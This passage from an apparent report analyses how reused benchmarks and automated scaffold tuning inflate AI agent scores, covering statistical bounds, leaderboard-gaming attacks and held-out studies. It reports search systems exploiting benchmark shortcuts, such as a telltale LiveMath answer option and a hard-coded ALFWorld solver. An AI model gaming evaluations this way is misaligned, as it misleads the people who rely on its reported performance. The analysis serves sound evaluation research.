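An average doesn't tell a reader how wrong one particular score might be. For that, statisticians use Hoeffding's inequality. For one scaffold and *n* independent tasks, the probability that the score differs from the true success rate by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²*n*). The true rate is the success rate over the whole population that the tasks came from. For *k* scaffolds, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most *k* times as large, 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*), as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out for contest entries. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

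ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

Here *k* counts scaffolds, not attempts at a task. With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores lie within ε of their true rates, so the developer may report whichever is highest. At δ = 0.05 the margins are:

| Tasks | 1 scaffold | 100 scaffolds | 1,000,000 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 points | 32 points | 47 points |
| 1,507 | 3.5 points | 5.2 points | 7.6 points |

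The margin of error depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of scaffolds, which enters the bound only through a logarithm. Even for one untuned scaffold on 40 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 21 points. That bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation would give about 15.

### When later scaffolds depend on earlier scores

All of this assumes that the developer chose her scaffolds without seeing any results. If she writes the second scaffold in response to the first one's score, it depends on the tasks, because other tasks would have led her to write a different one. Hoeffding's inequality covers only a scaffold chosen independently of the randomly drawn tasks, so it no longer applies to the second one.

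One way to repair the argument is to count every scaffold she might have written. Suppose her choices depend only on the scores so far. A benchmark of *n* tasks has *n* + 1 possible scores, so there are *n* + 1 possible second scaffolds, (*n* + 1)² possible third ones, and so on. On CyberGym, there are 1,508⁹ possible tenth scaffolds. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the possible scaffolds gives a margin of 15 points, compared with 4.5 for ten scaffolds fixed in advance. In general, the margin for *k* scaffolds grows like √(*k* ln *n* / *n*) instead of √(ln *k* / *n*).

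That could just be a pessimistic way of counting. Blum and Hardt show that it mostly isn't, with an attack on a contest leaderboard. Contestants submit a list of yes/no labels for *n* items, and the website shows what share of them is correct. The attacker knows nothing about the items and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit *k* lists of random labels.
2. Note the score of each list. About half will land above 50% by luck.
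3. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√*n* on average, and the vote adds up these advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list scores about 0.5 + 0.23√(*k*/*n*), as long as *k* is well below *n*. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 items, that comes to about 61%, whereas picking the best of the 1,000 would give under 53%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard, the final list looked much better than chance on the leaderboard but stayed at chance, 50%, on the other 8,000.

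Only the last submission depends on feedback, so one adaptive step is enough to produce the √(*k*/*n*) error if that step combines the information from all the earlier scores.

The attack would fail on Cybench as it stands. Nobody guesses flags correctly half of the time, and a majority vote among agents that haven't found the flag doesn't produce one. What does carry over is switching. Suppose a scaffold contains two sets of instructions, A and B, that succeed on different tasks, and a rule that picks one of them for each task. Random rules can then take the place of random lists. The result can't exceed the share of tasks that at least one of A and B solves, but that ceiling may be high. In the CORE-Bench comparison described earlier, two scaffolds each solved 32 of 39 tasks and together solved 38. Perfect switching would have added six tasks, or 15 points, without the agent becoming any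 better at unfamiliar work. (Some of those six were probably luck.)

The random version of the attack is expensive, since a thousand CyberGym runs would cost $3 million at Wang and colleagues' estimate of $3,000 each. But a developer who can see which tasks each run solved can run A and B once each and make a table of which to use for each task. Few people would call that table an improved scaffold, but a long prompt with a special hint for every failure in the logs is a step towards such a table.

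### Counting the bits of feedback

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this kind of counting into a general rule. If everything the developer learned from the tasks fits into *b* bits, meaning the answers to *b* yes/no questions, she could have ended up with at most 2ᵇ different scaffolds. For each of these, the probability that its score exceeds its true rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²*n*). Multiplying by 2ᵇ, setting the result equal to δ and solving gives

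ε = √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*))

At δ = 0.05, ten bits of feedback on 1,507 tasks give a margin of about 6 points. A developer who asks ten times only whether the score went up gets at most ten bits. A single exact score can convey 10.6 bits, because it has 1,508 possible values. A full list of which tasks passed and which failed can convey *n* bits for *n* tasks. In that case *n* cancels out of the formula, and the margin is at least 59 points however large the benchmark is. With three such lists, the margin exceeds 100 points.

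The developer can instead count the bits in the finished scaffold, if that gives a smaller number. A prompt of 5,000 bits is 625 characters at eight bits each, or roughly 100 words. For a prompt of that length and 1,507 tasks, the formula gives a bound of 107 points, which is uninformative because no score can be wrong by more than 100.

The bound also isn't evidence of overfitting. depthfirst's scaffold surely takes far more than 5,000 bits to write down, yet it scored two points higher on the 1,320 test tasks than on the 50 development tasks. The bound has to cover the worst of all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, including ones that amount to a list of answers. Developers mostly try prompts that they expect to help on any task, and the formula doesn't account for that.

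### Thresholdout

If feedback is what does the damage, a benchmark's organiser could ration it. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm Thresholdout does this with a program that keeps the held-out tasks to itself and answers the developer's requests:

1. The developer tunes on the development set as much as she likes and submits a scaffold.
2. The program scores the scaffold on both sets and checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, with some random noise in the comparison.
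3. If they don't, it returns the development score. She knew that already, so all she learns about the held-out set is that the scores agree.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with noise added.

The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee first developed to protect people's records in databases. With this guarantee, the answers would look almost the same if the organiser swapped any one task for another, so they reveal little about any single task that a developer could fit her scaffold to. Dwork and colleagues prove that the program can handle a number of submissions exponential in *n*, as long as the development score is misleading at most about *n*² times.

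Adding noise is less useful for small benchmarks, because there has to be enough of it to mask the effect of a single task. On a set as small as Cybench, that much noise would hide most of the differences between scaffolds that developers care about.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes releasing even less information. The developer asks whether her scaffold passes a test on the held-out set, such as beating the seed scaffold by five points, and is told only yes or no. Every answer before the first yes is no, so in principle she could have written out her whole sequence of attempts beforehand by assuming that each one would fail. The bound for scaffolds fixed in advance therefore applies, which is 5.2 points for 100 attempts on 1,507 tasks.

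A few yes answers widen the margin only slightly. If at most three of 100 answers are yes, there are 166,751 possible sequences of answers, or about 17 bits, and the margin is 7 points. With no limit on the number of yeses, the margin would be 15 points. However, the developer never learns how good the scaffold is, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another untouched set to measure the finished result.

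### The Ladder

Leaderboards need to publish numbers, so a yes or no isn't enough. Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a number only when somebody sets a clear record. In terms of success rates, it works like this:

1. Start with no record.
2. Score each new scaffold privately.
3. If the score beats the record by more than a step η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η, as the new record.
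4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

This defeats the majority-vote attack because most random lists never set a record, and the attacker learns almost nothing about which of them were lucky. The proof counts possible histories. Since a score can't exceed 100%, the record can rise by η only about 1/η times, and between rises the published number doesn't change. The probability that the record is off by more than ε + η after *k* submissions is at most

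exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) ln(4*k*/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen η, the error is of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestants follow. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(ln *k* / *n*), even when contestants choose all their submissions in advance.

Those orders of growth leave out constants, which are large enough to make the guarantee weak for security benchmarks. For 100 submissions on CyberGym at δ = 0.05, the inequality bounds the error at 28 points with the best choice of η. That is better than the 49 points from counting histories of exact scores, but still too wide for a published result. On 40 tasks the bound exceeds 100 points, so it is worthless. The bound starts to be informative with tens of thousands of test items.

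In practice the Ladder does better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt describe a version without a fixed step, which requires a new entry to beat the record by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a new scaffold and the record holder disagree on eight of 40 tasks. If the new one wins five and loses three, it is 5 points ahead, but the standard error is 7.1 points, so the old record stands. If it wins six and loses two, it is 10 points ahead with a standard error of 7.0, so the leaderboard updates. Under the simulated attack, this version's published score stayed within the range expected by chance among random lists. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because its statistics also assume that entries are chosen without feedback.

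They also suggest that careful researchers do what the Ladder does without knowing it. Researchers who respond only when a new result is well above the previous best learn little about the test set's quirks. This may partly explain why image-recognition benchmarks and Kaggle contests have stayed more reliable than they would in the worst case.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a weakness in leaderboards that matters for small benchmarks. They simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each, none of which was related to the outcome, and used about 40 of the patients for the leaderboard. An attacker submits one model per measurement and keeps the measurement whose model last set a new best score. The attacker then tries adding each of the other measurements, again keeps the last one to set a new best score, and repeats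 the process. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing the average. The error on new patients should still be close to 1.

Scaffold developers ordinarily tune by keeping any change that raises the best score so far and building on it, though none makes 10,000 submissions. Turtayev and colleagues worked in much the same way on 85 tasks. To make small lucky gains harder to recognise, Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose publishing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead of the exact score.

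The Ladder also assumes that each contestant works alone. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one contestant has *M* accounts, the Ladder needs about *M*/ε³ test items, ignoring logarithms, to keep the error within ε. It therefore needs about ten times as many items for ten accounts as for one. Separate teams that copy each other's published scaffolds and prompts probably fall between one contestant with many accounts and many independent contestants.

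### What no algorithm can guarantee

The Ladder gives accurate scores only for the best entry so far. Two results show that, in general, no algorithm can keep every answer accurate however long people go on asking.

Two 2014 papers study an algorithm that holds *n* samples and must estimate averages over the population they came from. If the analyst fixes all her questions in advance, plain sample averages remain accurate for a number of questions exponential in *n*. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that once each question may depend on earlier answers, no efficient algorithm can stay accurate beyond roughly *n*³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to order *n*². The limit can't go much lower, because an earlier algorithm by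 Dwork and colleagues handles about *n*² questions.

Hardt and Ullman's proof constructs an analyst who works out which samples the algorithm holds. She uses a fingerprinting code, a technique invented to trace pirated films to the buyer who leaked them. About *n*² specially designed questions expose one sample. She excludes that sample from later questions and repeats this until only a few remain unknown. The algorithm is then effectively answering from those few samples, so she can easily find a question it gets wrong. Encryption hides from the algorithm how her questions treat data it doesn't hold. The proof therefore assumes, as nearly all cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that doesn't need this assumption. It holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power,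 provided that each data point has enough features.

For CyberGym, *n*² is about 2.3 million, and for Cybench it is 1,600. These aren't exact thresholds because the theorems leave out constants. The proof also assumes an adversary who knows the population and asks questions no engineer would ask, so the results rule out a universal safeguard but don't imply that thirty rounds of sensible prompt editing will ruin a benchmark.

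### Benchmarks that report several scores

Developers who test agents on a security benchmark usually see more than one number. On NYU CTF Bench, they look at how their agents do in each of six task categories, as well as at cost and speed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) asks whether the Ladder's protection still holds when developers get this extra feedback.

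In their model, each entry has *d* scores, and a user may ask which entry is best under any weighting of the scores. The leaderboard must accurately report the best entry's value under that weighting. As with the Ladder, it doesn't have to be accurate about the other entries.

In the main theorem, the number of test items needed for a fixed accuracy depends on the number of submissions, *k*, and the number of criteria, *d*. If *d* is fixed, the requirement grows like ln *k*, just as it would if people chose all their submissions in advance. If *d* is more than a constant multiple of ln *k*, it grows like √*k*, as it would for arbitrary adaptive questions. Between these two regimes, the number of extra items needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with *d*. For a million submissions, ln *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000.

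The reason is that more entries can be best at something. Take three scaffolds with the following failure rates, adapted from an example of Allouah and Duchi's:

| Scaffold | Web tasks failed | Cryptography tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% |

With equal weights, the first scaffold fails 50% of tasks and the second fails 40%, so the second sets a record by 10 points. The third fails 50% and sets no record. But for a user who cares only about cryptography, the third scaffold beats the second by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves both this user and one who uses equal weights has to publish something about all three scaffolds.

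Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest such sequence, in which each new entry becomes best by a margin γ under some permitted weighting. If users may choose any weighting, frontier capacity can grow exponentially with *d*. The number of test items needed is at least a constant times the square root of the smaller of *k* and the frontier capacity, plus a term in ln *k*. In the proof, an adversary submits entries that are certain to be best under their own weightings. Each one forces the leaderboard to publish a value that reveals how much chance raised or lowered the entry's score on the test set. The Ladder depends on publishing no new value for most entries, which is impossible here.

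Publishing only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem. The adversary can submit an entry with an unknown average alongside one with a known average, see which wins, and narrow down the unknown average by binary search.

Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users may compare entries on only one category at a time, the capacity is 1 + *d*⌊1/γ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For six categories and a 5-point margin, the capacity is 121, and it grows only in proportion to the number of categories. Publishing a table of every entrant's six category scores doesn't restrict the weightings, because readers can compute any weighted score from it.

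Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to this setting. Their Frontier Ladder retains an entry's scores only if they beat all previously retained scores by a margin under at least one permitted weighting, and it adds noise to what it publishes. The number of test items it needs also depends on the square root of frontier capacity, so this number is close to the lower bound, differing by logarithmic factors and some dependence on *d* and the required accuracy.

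Allouah and Duchi tested whether this matters on real data by running the switching attack described above on archived results from four general language-model benchmarks. They used a separate calibration set to pick two models that fail on different questions, then generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one model or the other. They could score every rule from the archive without running a model. One attacker saw the overall score only when a rule set a new record. The other received Pareto feedback, meaning it saw a rule's category scores whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten that rule in every category. Each attacker combined the useful rules by majority vote into a final entry, which Allouah and Duchi tested on held-out questions. They repeated this 250 times with different splits.

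| Benchmark | Categories | Reused questions | Score gap, Pareto / overall only | False winners, Pareto / overall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 points | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 points | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 points | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 points | 100% / 61% |

The score gap is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final entry ranked first on held-out questions in any trial.

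The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. The attacker with overall scores saw an average of only 0.008 records per trial from the random rules, so it had almost nothing to combine. The attacker with Pareto feedback saw the scores of nearly 13,000 rules out of about 32,800 submissions.

The other rows are harder to interpret because the gap includes ordinary sampling differences between the reused and held-out questions. These would exist without any attack and must be considerable on LiveBench, which has 204 questions. On LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the two models was already ranked first overall, so a little luck may have been enough to produce a false winner. That could explain why those two benchmarks have the highest false-winner rates with overall scores alone. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is stronger evidence because both attackers submitted the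 same random rules on the same splits. The 95% interval for this difference is above zero on all four benchmarks.

Requiring bigger improvements before publishing anything reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a minimum margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 67% with Pareto feedback and 8% with overall scores. Larger margins lowered the rates further but began to hide real improvements.

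Allouah and Duchi used a separate simulation to isolate the effect of the number of criteria. With 2,000 test items and 4,096 submissions, the error grew with the number of criteria up to 36. At that point the leaderboard revealed how lucky every candidate had been, so extra criteria made no difference. At the largest number of submissions, the 90th-percentile error was more than four times as large as with a single score.

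These are deliberate attacks that use thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The switching is realistic enough for security agents, since Microsoft's MDASH already divides work among several models and someone must decide which model handles which kind of task. If developers base those decisions on category scores from the test set, they do by hand a small part of what the attack automates.

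### Related tasks and whole transcripts

Every bound so far assumes the tasks are independent draws from one population, but CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from only 188 projects, so many of them are related.

The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in a task's project, averaged over tasks, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a project. Suppose the ten largest projects have 50 tasks each and the remaining tasks are spread evenly over the other 178, so that *m* is about 20. A correlation of 0.1 then reduces the 1,507 tasks to the equivalent of about 510 independent ones, and the margin for a single scaffold rises from 3.5 to 6 points. If all of a project's tasks succeed or fail together, the 1,507 tasks are equivalent to about 74 independent ones, and the margin is 16 points. The real correlation is probably closer to 0.1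 than to 1, since even bugs in the same project can differ a great deal. It could be estimated from per-task results.

The population is also an idealisation. Cybench selected its 40 tasks from four competitions rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. Even where the idealisation is reasonable, the "true rate" in these theorems is the rate on new tasks produced in the same way. The bounds therefore cover run-to-run luck and fit to the particular tasks, but not fit to the benchmark format, which the new tasks would share.

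The theory's least realistic assumption is that developers see only scores. Scaffold developers also read transcripts, and one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of bits about a single task, including the name of the faulty function and the input that nearly worked. If the description-length bound counts all the information a developer has read, it is useless after the first transcript. Thresholdout and the Ladder don't help either when the developer has the benchmark on her own computer, because she can see the results without going through them.

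The margin can be much smaller if it is calculated from the information in the developer's choice rather than from how much she read. Suppose she had decided beforehand to change only the turn limit, which Turtayev and colleagues raised after reading their logs, and to choose among eight values. Her choice would carry only three bits, however many logs she read. On 85 tasks the margin would be 17 points, compared with 13 for a scaffold chosen without any feedback. A paragraph of advice based on the same logs could carry thousands of bits, and then the theory can't be used to distinguish a good general lesson from advice that encodes the answers. She could tell them apart by running the scaffold on new tasks.

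## What reused test sets did in image recognition and in automatic scaffold search

In 2019, image-recognition researchers ran that check on two benchmarks that the field had reused for almost a decade, and the results were much better than the theoretical worst case. In 2026, the results of checks on automatically tuned scaffolds were much worse. Vulnerability-finding benchmarks resemble both cases in some ways, so it matters why the results differ.

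### New test sets for old image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs that programs sort into classes, such as cars or breeds of dog. Researchers had compared programs on the same test images for years and often chose settings by their test scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark, repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger archive as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photos from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions.

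Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about a point. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three gaps. In terms of accuracy *A*, with S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, and D and D′ for the populations behind them:

*A*(S) − *A*(S′) = [*A*(S) − *A*(D)] + [*A*(D) − *A*(D′)] + [*A*(D′) − *A*(S′)]

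The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, which grows if people fit their classifiers to the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new images are harder. The third is sampling error.

Comparing classifiers from a decade of work can separate the first two gaps, which a single classifier's drop in accuracy can't do. Later classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new images, even though they came after more rounds of tuning on the old ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times old accuracy minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it was about 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed.

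The images in the new ImageNet test set were probably harder than the originals. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new set from the same pool of photos, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how many paid workers had agreed that a photo showed its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement. Since a detail of image selection can move scores by 14 points, harder images could explain the drop without adaptive overfitting.

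The study rules out the possibility that most of the progress was an illusion, but it doesn't rule out overfitting altogether. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse might have caused every classifier to drop by about the same number of points, which would leave the slopes unchanged. The slopes also look less reassuring if one counts errors. On the old CIFAR-10 images, the best classifier made a ninth as many errors as an older method that didn't use deep learning (1.6% against 14.4%). On the new images, it made a sixth as many (4.5% against 26.9%). Overfitting could explain some of that difference, but so could a few new images that every classifier gets wrong.

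### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, offers a cleaner comparison. It shuffles the test examples and splits them into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission, but see their private score only when the contest ends. If the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so a gap between the two scores comes from either chance or overfitting.

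Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It focused on the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, and in nearly all of them the two scores rose together. The largest of these had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. In the four largest, even the top tenth of submissions had public and private scores only about a point apart, and in one of the four the private scores were higher.

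Statistical tests found more large gaps than a random split would usually produce, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting may well have occurred, but with test sets this large, statistical tests can detect differences too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues warn that their model of chance is idealised, because many submissions resemble each other.

Three contests didn't fit the pattern. One didn't have a properly random split. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so many were closely related. CyberGym's tasks are also related to one another, but less so. The third had a public test set of only 90 examples, though that is more than twice the number of tasks in Cybench.

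### Similar classifiers share their luck

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proposed a reason for these results. Two classifiers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors were independent, with error rates μ₁ and μ₂, they would agree with probability

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers, this formula predicts an average similarity of 0.62, but the actual average was 0.85. A test set that happens to favor one of these classifiers probably favors the others too, so picking the best one inflates the score only slightly. Under the standard bound, 257,397 classifiers chosen in advance can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between classifiers raises that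 number about fourfold.

The similarity persists when later choices depend on earlier results. Mania and colleagues ran an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10 and compared 20 of the designs, chosen at random. The designs agreed on 97.5% of images. With the same average accuracy but independent errors, they would have agreed on about 94%.

Mania and colleagues leave open whether this holds outside image recognition. In the CORE-Bench comparison described earlier, two scaffolds running the same model had the same outcome on 69% of tasks. Independent errors would give 71%, so the scaffolds were no more alike than chance. This is only one pair, and random variation between runs lowers agreement. Successive revisions of one scaffold are surely more alike than two separate products. Still, scaffold developers can't assume they have the protection that image researchers had.

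### Automatic search on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested scaffold tuning directly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. An automatic search system called AHE started from a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. After each round of attempts, a second agent running the same model read a summary of the logs and revised the scaffold. Of the 89 tasks, 45 were for revising the scaffold, 10 for choosing which version to keep, and 34 for testing.

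The average test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Each model attempted each test task twice, so one attempt counts for about 1.5 points, and the gain and the loss each amount to roughly one attempt. With double the search budget, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points instead.

The paper attributes this to severe overfitting, but even when the search used all 89 tasks for both tuning and scoring, the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The paper reports no scores on the 45 search tasks for the held-out comparison, so readers can't calculate how much the search overfit there. The held-out test is also small enough that it could have missed a real gain of a few points. If repeated attempts at a typical task have a variance of about 0.1, the standard error of the average change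 is about 3 points. The safest reading is that the search found little that helped on any tasks.

The paper also tests whether retries would have been a better use of the computing. Five independent attempts with the seed scaffold solved 82.0% of the 89 tasks at least once, against 79.0% for five attempts made during the search. The paper compares the 82.0% with the search's 69.7% as well, but the latter is for a single attempt. The retries' three-point lead comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, the search was ahead, 89.3% to 87.1%. When no tests were available to identify a correct attempt, a model choosing the best of its own five attempts scored 72.3%, while the search scored 67.4%, slightly below the seed scaffold.

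One explanation in the paper is that scaffolds can add little on Terminal-Bench because a command line is enough for most tasks that a model can solve at all. The paper tests this on long games with unfamiliar rules, where an agent gets detailed feedback as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which rewards finishing in few moves, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its notes, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a tool for comparing symbols and finished all six levels in 256 moves, while a version that could only revise its notes had cleared one level after 1,415 moves. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gains were 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

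These gains are large, but each agent rewrote its scaffold for one game and was scored on that same game. That is fair if the goal is to win that game, as it would be if the goal were to find bugs in one particular program. The gains don't show that the revised scaffold would help with another game or program.

A different search system did produce a held-out gain on Terminal-Bench. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept 18 tasks for testing and tuned on the rest. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the average score on the 18 rose from 72.2% to 80.6%, a gain of 1.5 tasks. The same scaffold raised the scores of six other models on those tasks by 4 to 23 points. Run-to-run luck is unlikely to explain gains in all seven models, but they were all tested on the same 18 tasks, which may happen to suit the scaffold.

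Unlike AHE, this system looks up records of similar past tasks before each new one, so it may benefit from similarities among Terminal-Bench tasks. The gains were smaller on six other benchmarks, where the scaffold tuned on Terminal-Bench improved three scores by 3 to 6 points and left the others almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that they haven't isolated which component produced the gains.

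### Dividing a gain into three parts

A held-out score shows how much of a gain survives, but it doesn't show where the gain came from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, work this out with two extra scaffolds. One, *h*₀⁺, is the seed scaffold *h*₀ with as much computing per task as the tuned scaffold *h* uses, for example through more attempts. The other, *h*⁻, is the tuned scaffold without its benchmark-specific shortcuts, which an auditing agent finds and a person reviews. If S is the score on the search tasks, the three parts are:

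- Extra compute: T = S(*h*₀⁺) − S(*h*₀)
- Overfitting: O = S(*h*) − S(*h*⁻)
- Remainder: G = S(*h*⁻) − S(*h*₀⁺)

They add up to the whole gain, S(*h*) − S(*h*₀).

The search system Meta-Harness tuned a scaffold for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in real software. The tuned scaffold solved 13 more tasks than the seed scaffold. It warned the agent whenever a patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful patches on the search tasks had been short. Without that warning, it solved three fewer tasks. The tuned scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the seed. When Ding and colleagues compensated by giving the seed three attempts per task instead of two, the seed solved three more tasks. That leaves seven of the 13 tasks, which include the effect of a notice telling the agent when an edit had changed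 nothing.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of search system, model and benchmark, 21 of which had statistically significant gains. On average, overfitting accounted for at least 54% of the gain in those 21 and extra compute for 14%. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from their individual results, are far apart:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
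|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one prompt) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was the right answer every time, and all three search systems found this pattern. On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness wrote the smallest model a 503-line program that listed where household objects usually are. The program solved every search task without calling the language model.

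That program also solved 93.3% of held-out ALFWorld tasks. Ding and colleagues still count it as overfitting because it relies on the rules and vocabulary of one simulator, so it is fitted to the benchmark's format. LiveMath's held-out questions have the same weakness as its search questions. With its tuned scaffold, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71.

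The remainder is easy to mistake for real improvement. Tuning was also tested on SWE-bench with two other models. Of the 48 search tasks, Qwen3.6-27B solved four more after tuning and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved six more. The audit found no shortcuts and no extra compute, so the remainder was the entire gain in both cases, but both tuned scaffolds did worse than the seed scaffold on 50 held-out tasks.

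The remainder is only an upper bound on real improvement because O leaves out shortcuts that nobody notices or that can't be removed without breaking something else. The remainder also includes luck, because the search keeps the highest-scoring of many versions. If a version wins through a few lucky runs, the auditor has no code to delete. The significance test doesn't account for this either, since it compares the winner with the seed without correcting for the number of versions tried.

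Outside ALFWorld, 15 combinations had significant gains on the search tasks. The held-out gain was smaller in 13 of these and less than half as large in eight. In four, the tuned scaffold did worse than the seed on the held-out tasks.

### Why a validation set did not prevent overfitting

The usual safeguard is to choose between versions on a validation set, whose tasks the search doesn't learn from directly. Ding and colleagues added one to Meta-Harness. The search received each version's overall validation score but not its results or logs on individual validation tasks. They then ran the version with the best search score and the version with the best validation score on a third set of tasks.

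Choosing by validation score gave a better result on the third set in 10 of 16 combinations and a worse result in the other 6. On average, it raised scores by 8.5 points on SWE-bench, 8.0 on ALFWorld and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered them slightly on CREATE. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the gain on the third set was still smaller than the original gain on the search tasks.

That last result is weak evidence about how well validation works for choosing a version. The comparison figure is the top version's score on the same tasks used to pick it, so it is inflated whichever version validation chooses, and even a perfect validation set could leave the same gap.

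The six worse choices are the real failures, and small validation sets are one likely cause. SWE-bench had 24 validation tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, which is larger than many differences between versions. The Terminal-Bench experiment had only ten, for a standard error of 16 points. The validation scores also influenced later versions, because the search had access to them while writing those versions. More tasks wouldn't solve the problem in LiveMath, where the telltale option also appears in the validation questions, so choosing by validation score rewards the shortcut.

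### Explaining the difference

More reuse of the tasks can't explain why scaffolds did worse, because Kaggle contestants made tens of thousands of submissions, while the Terminal-Bench search had a budget of five or ten attempts per task.

The number of tasks explains more. For choices fixed in advance, the bound from the previous section gives a margin of about half a point for 35,247 submissions on 249,344 examples, and 24 points for five scaffolds on 45 tasks. With so few tasks, luck alone could produce the SWE-bench gains that disappeared on held-out tasks, and the Kaggle contest with 90 public examples fits this pattern. But a larger LiveMath would still have rewarded the same shortcut if it had the same flaw.

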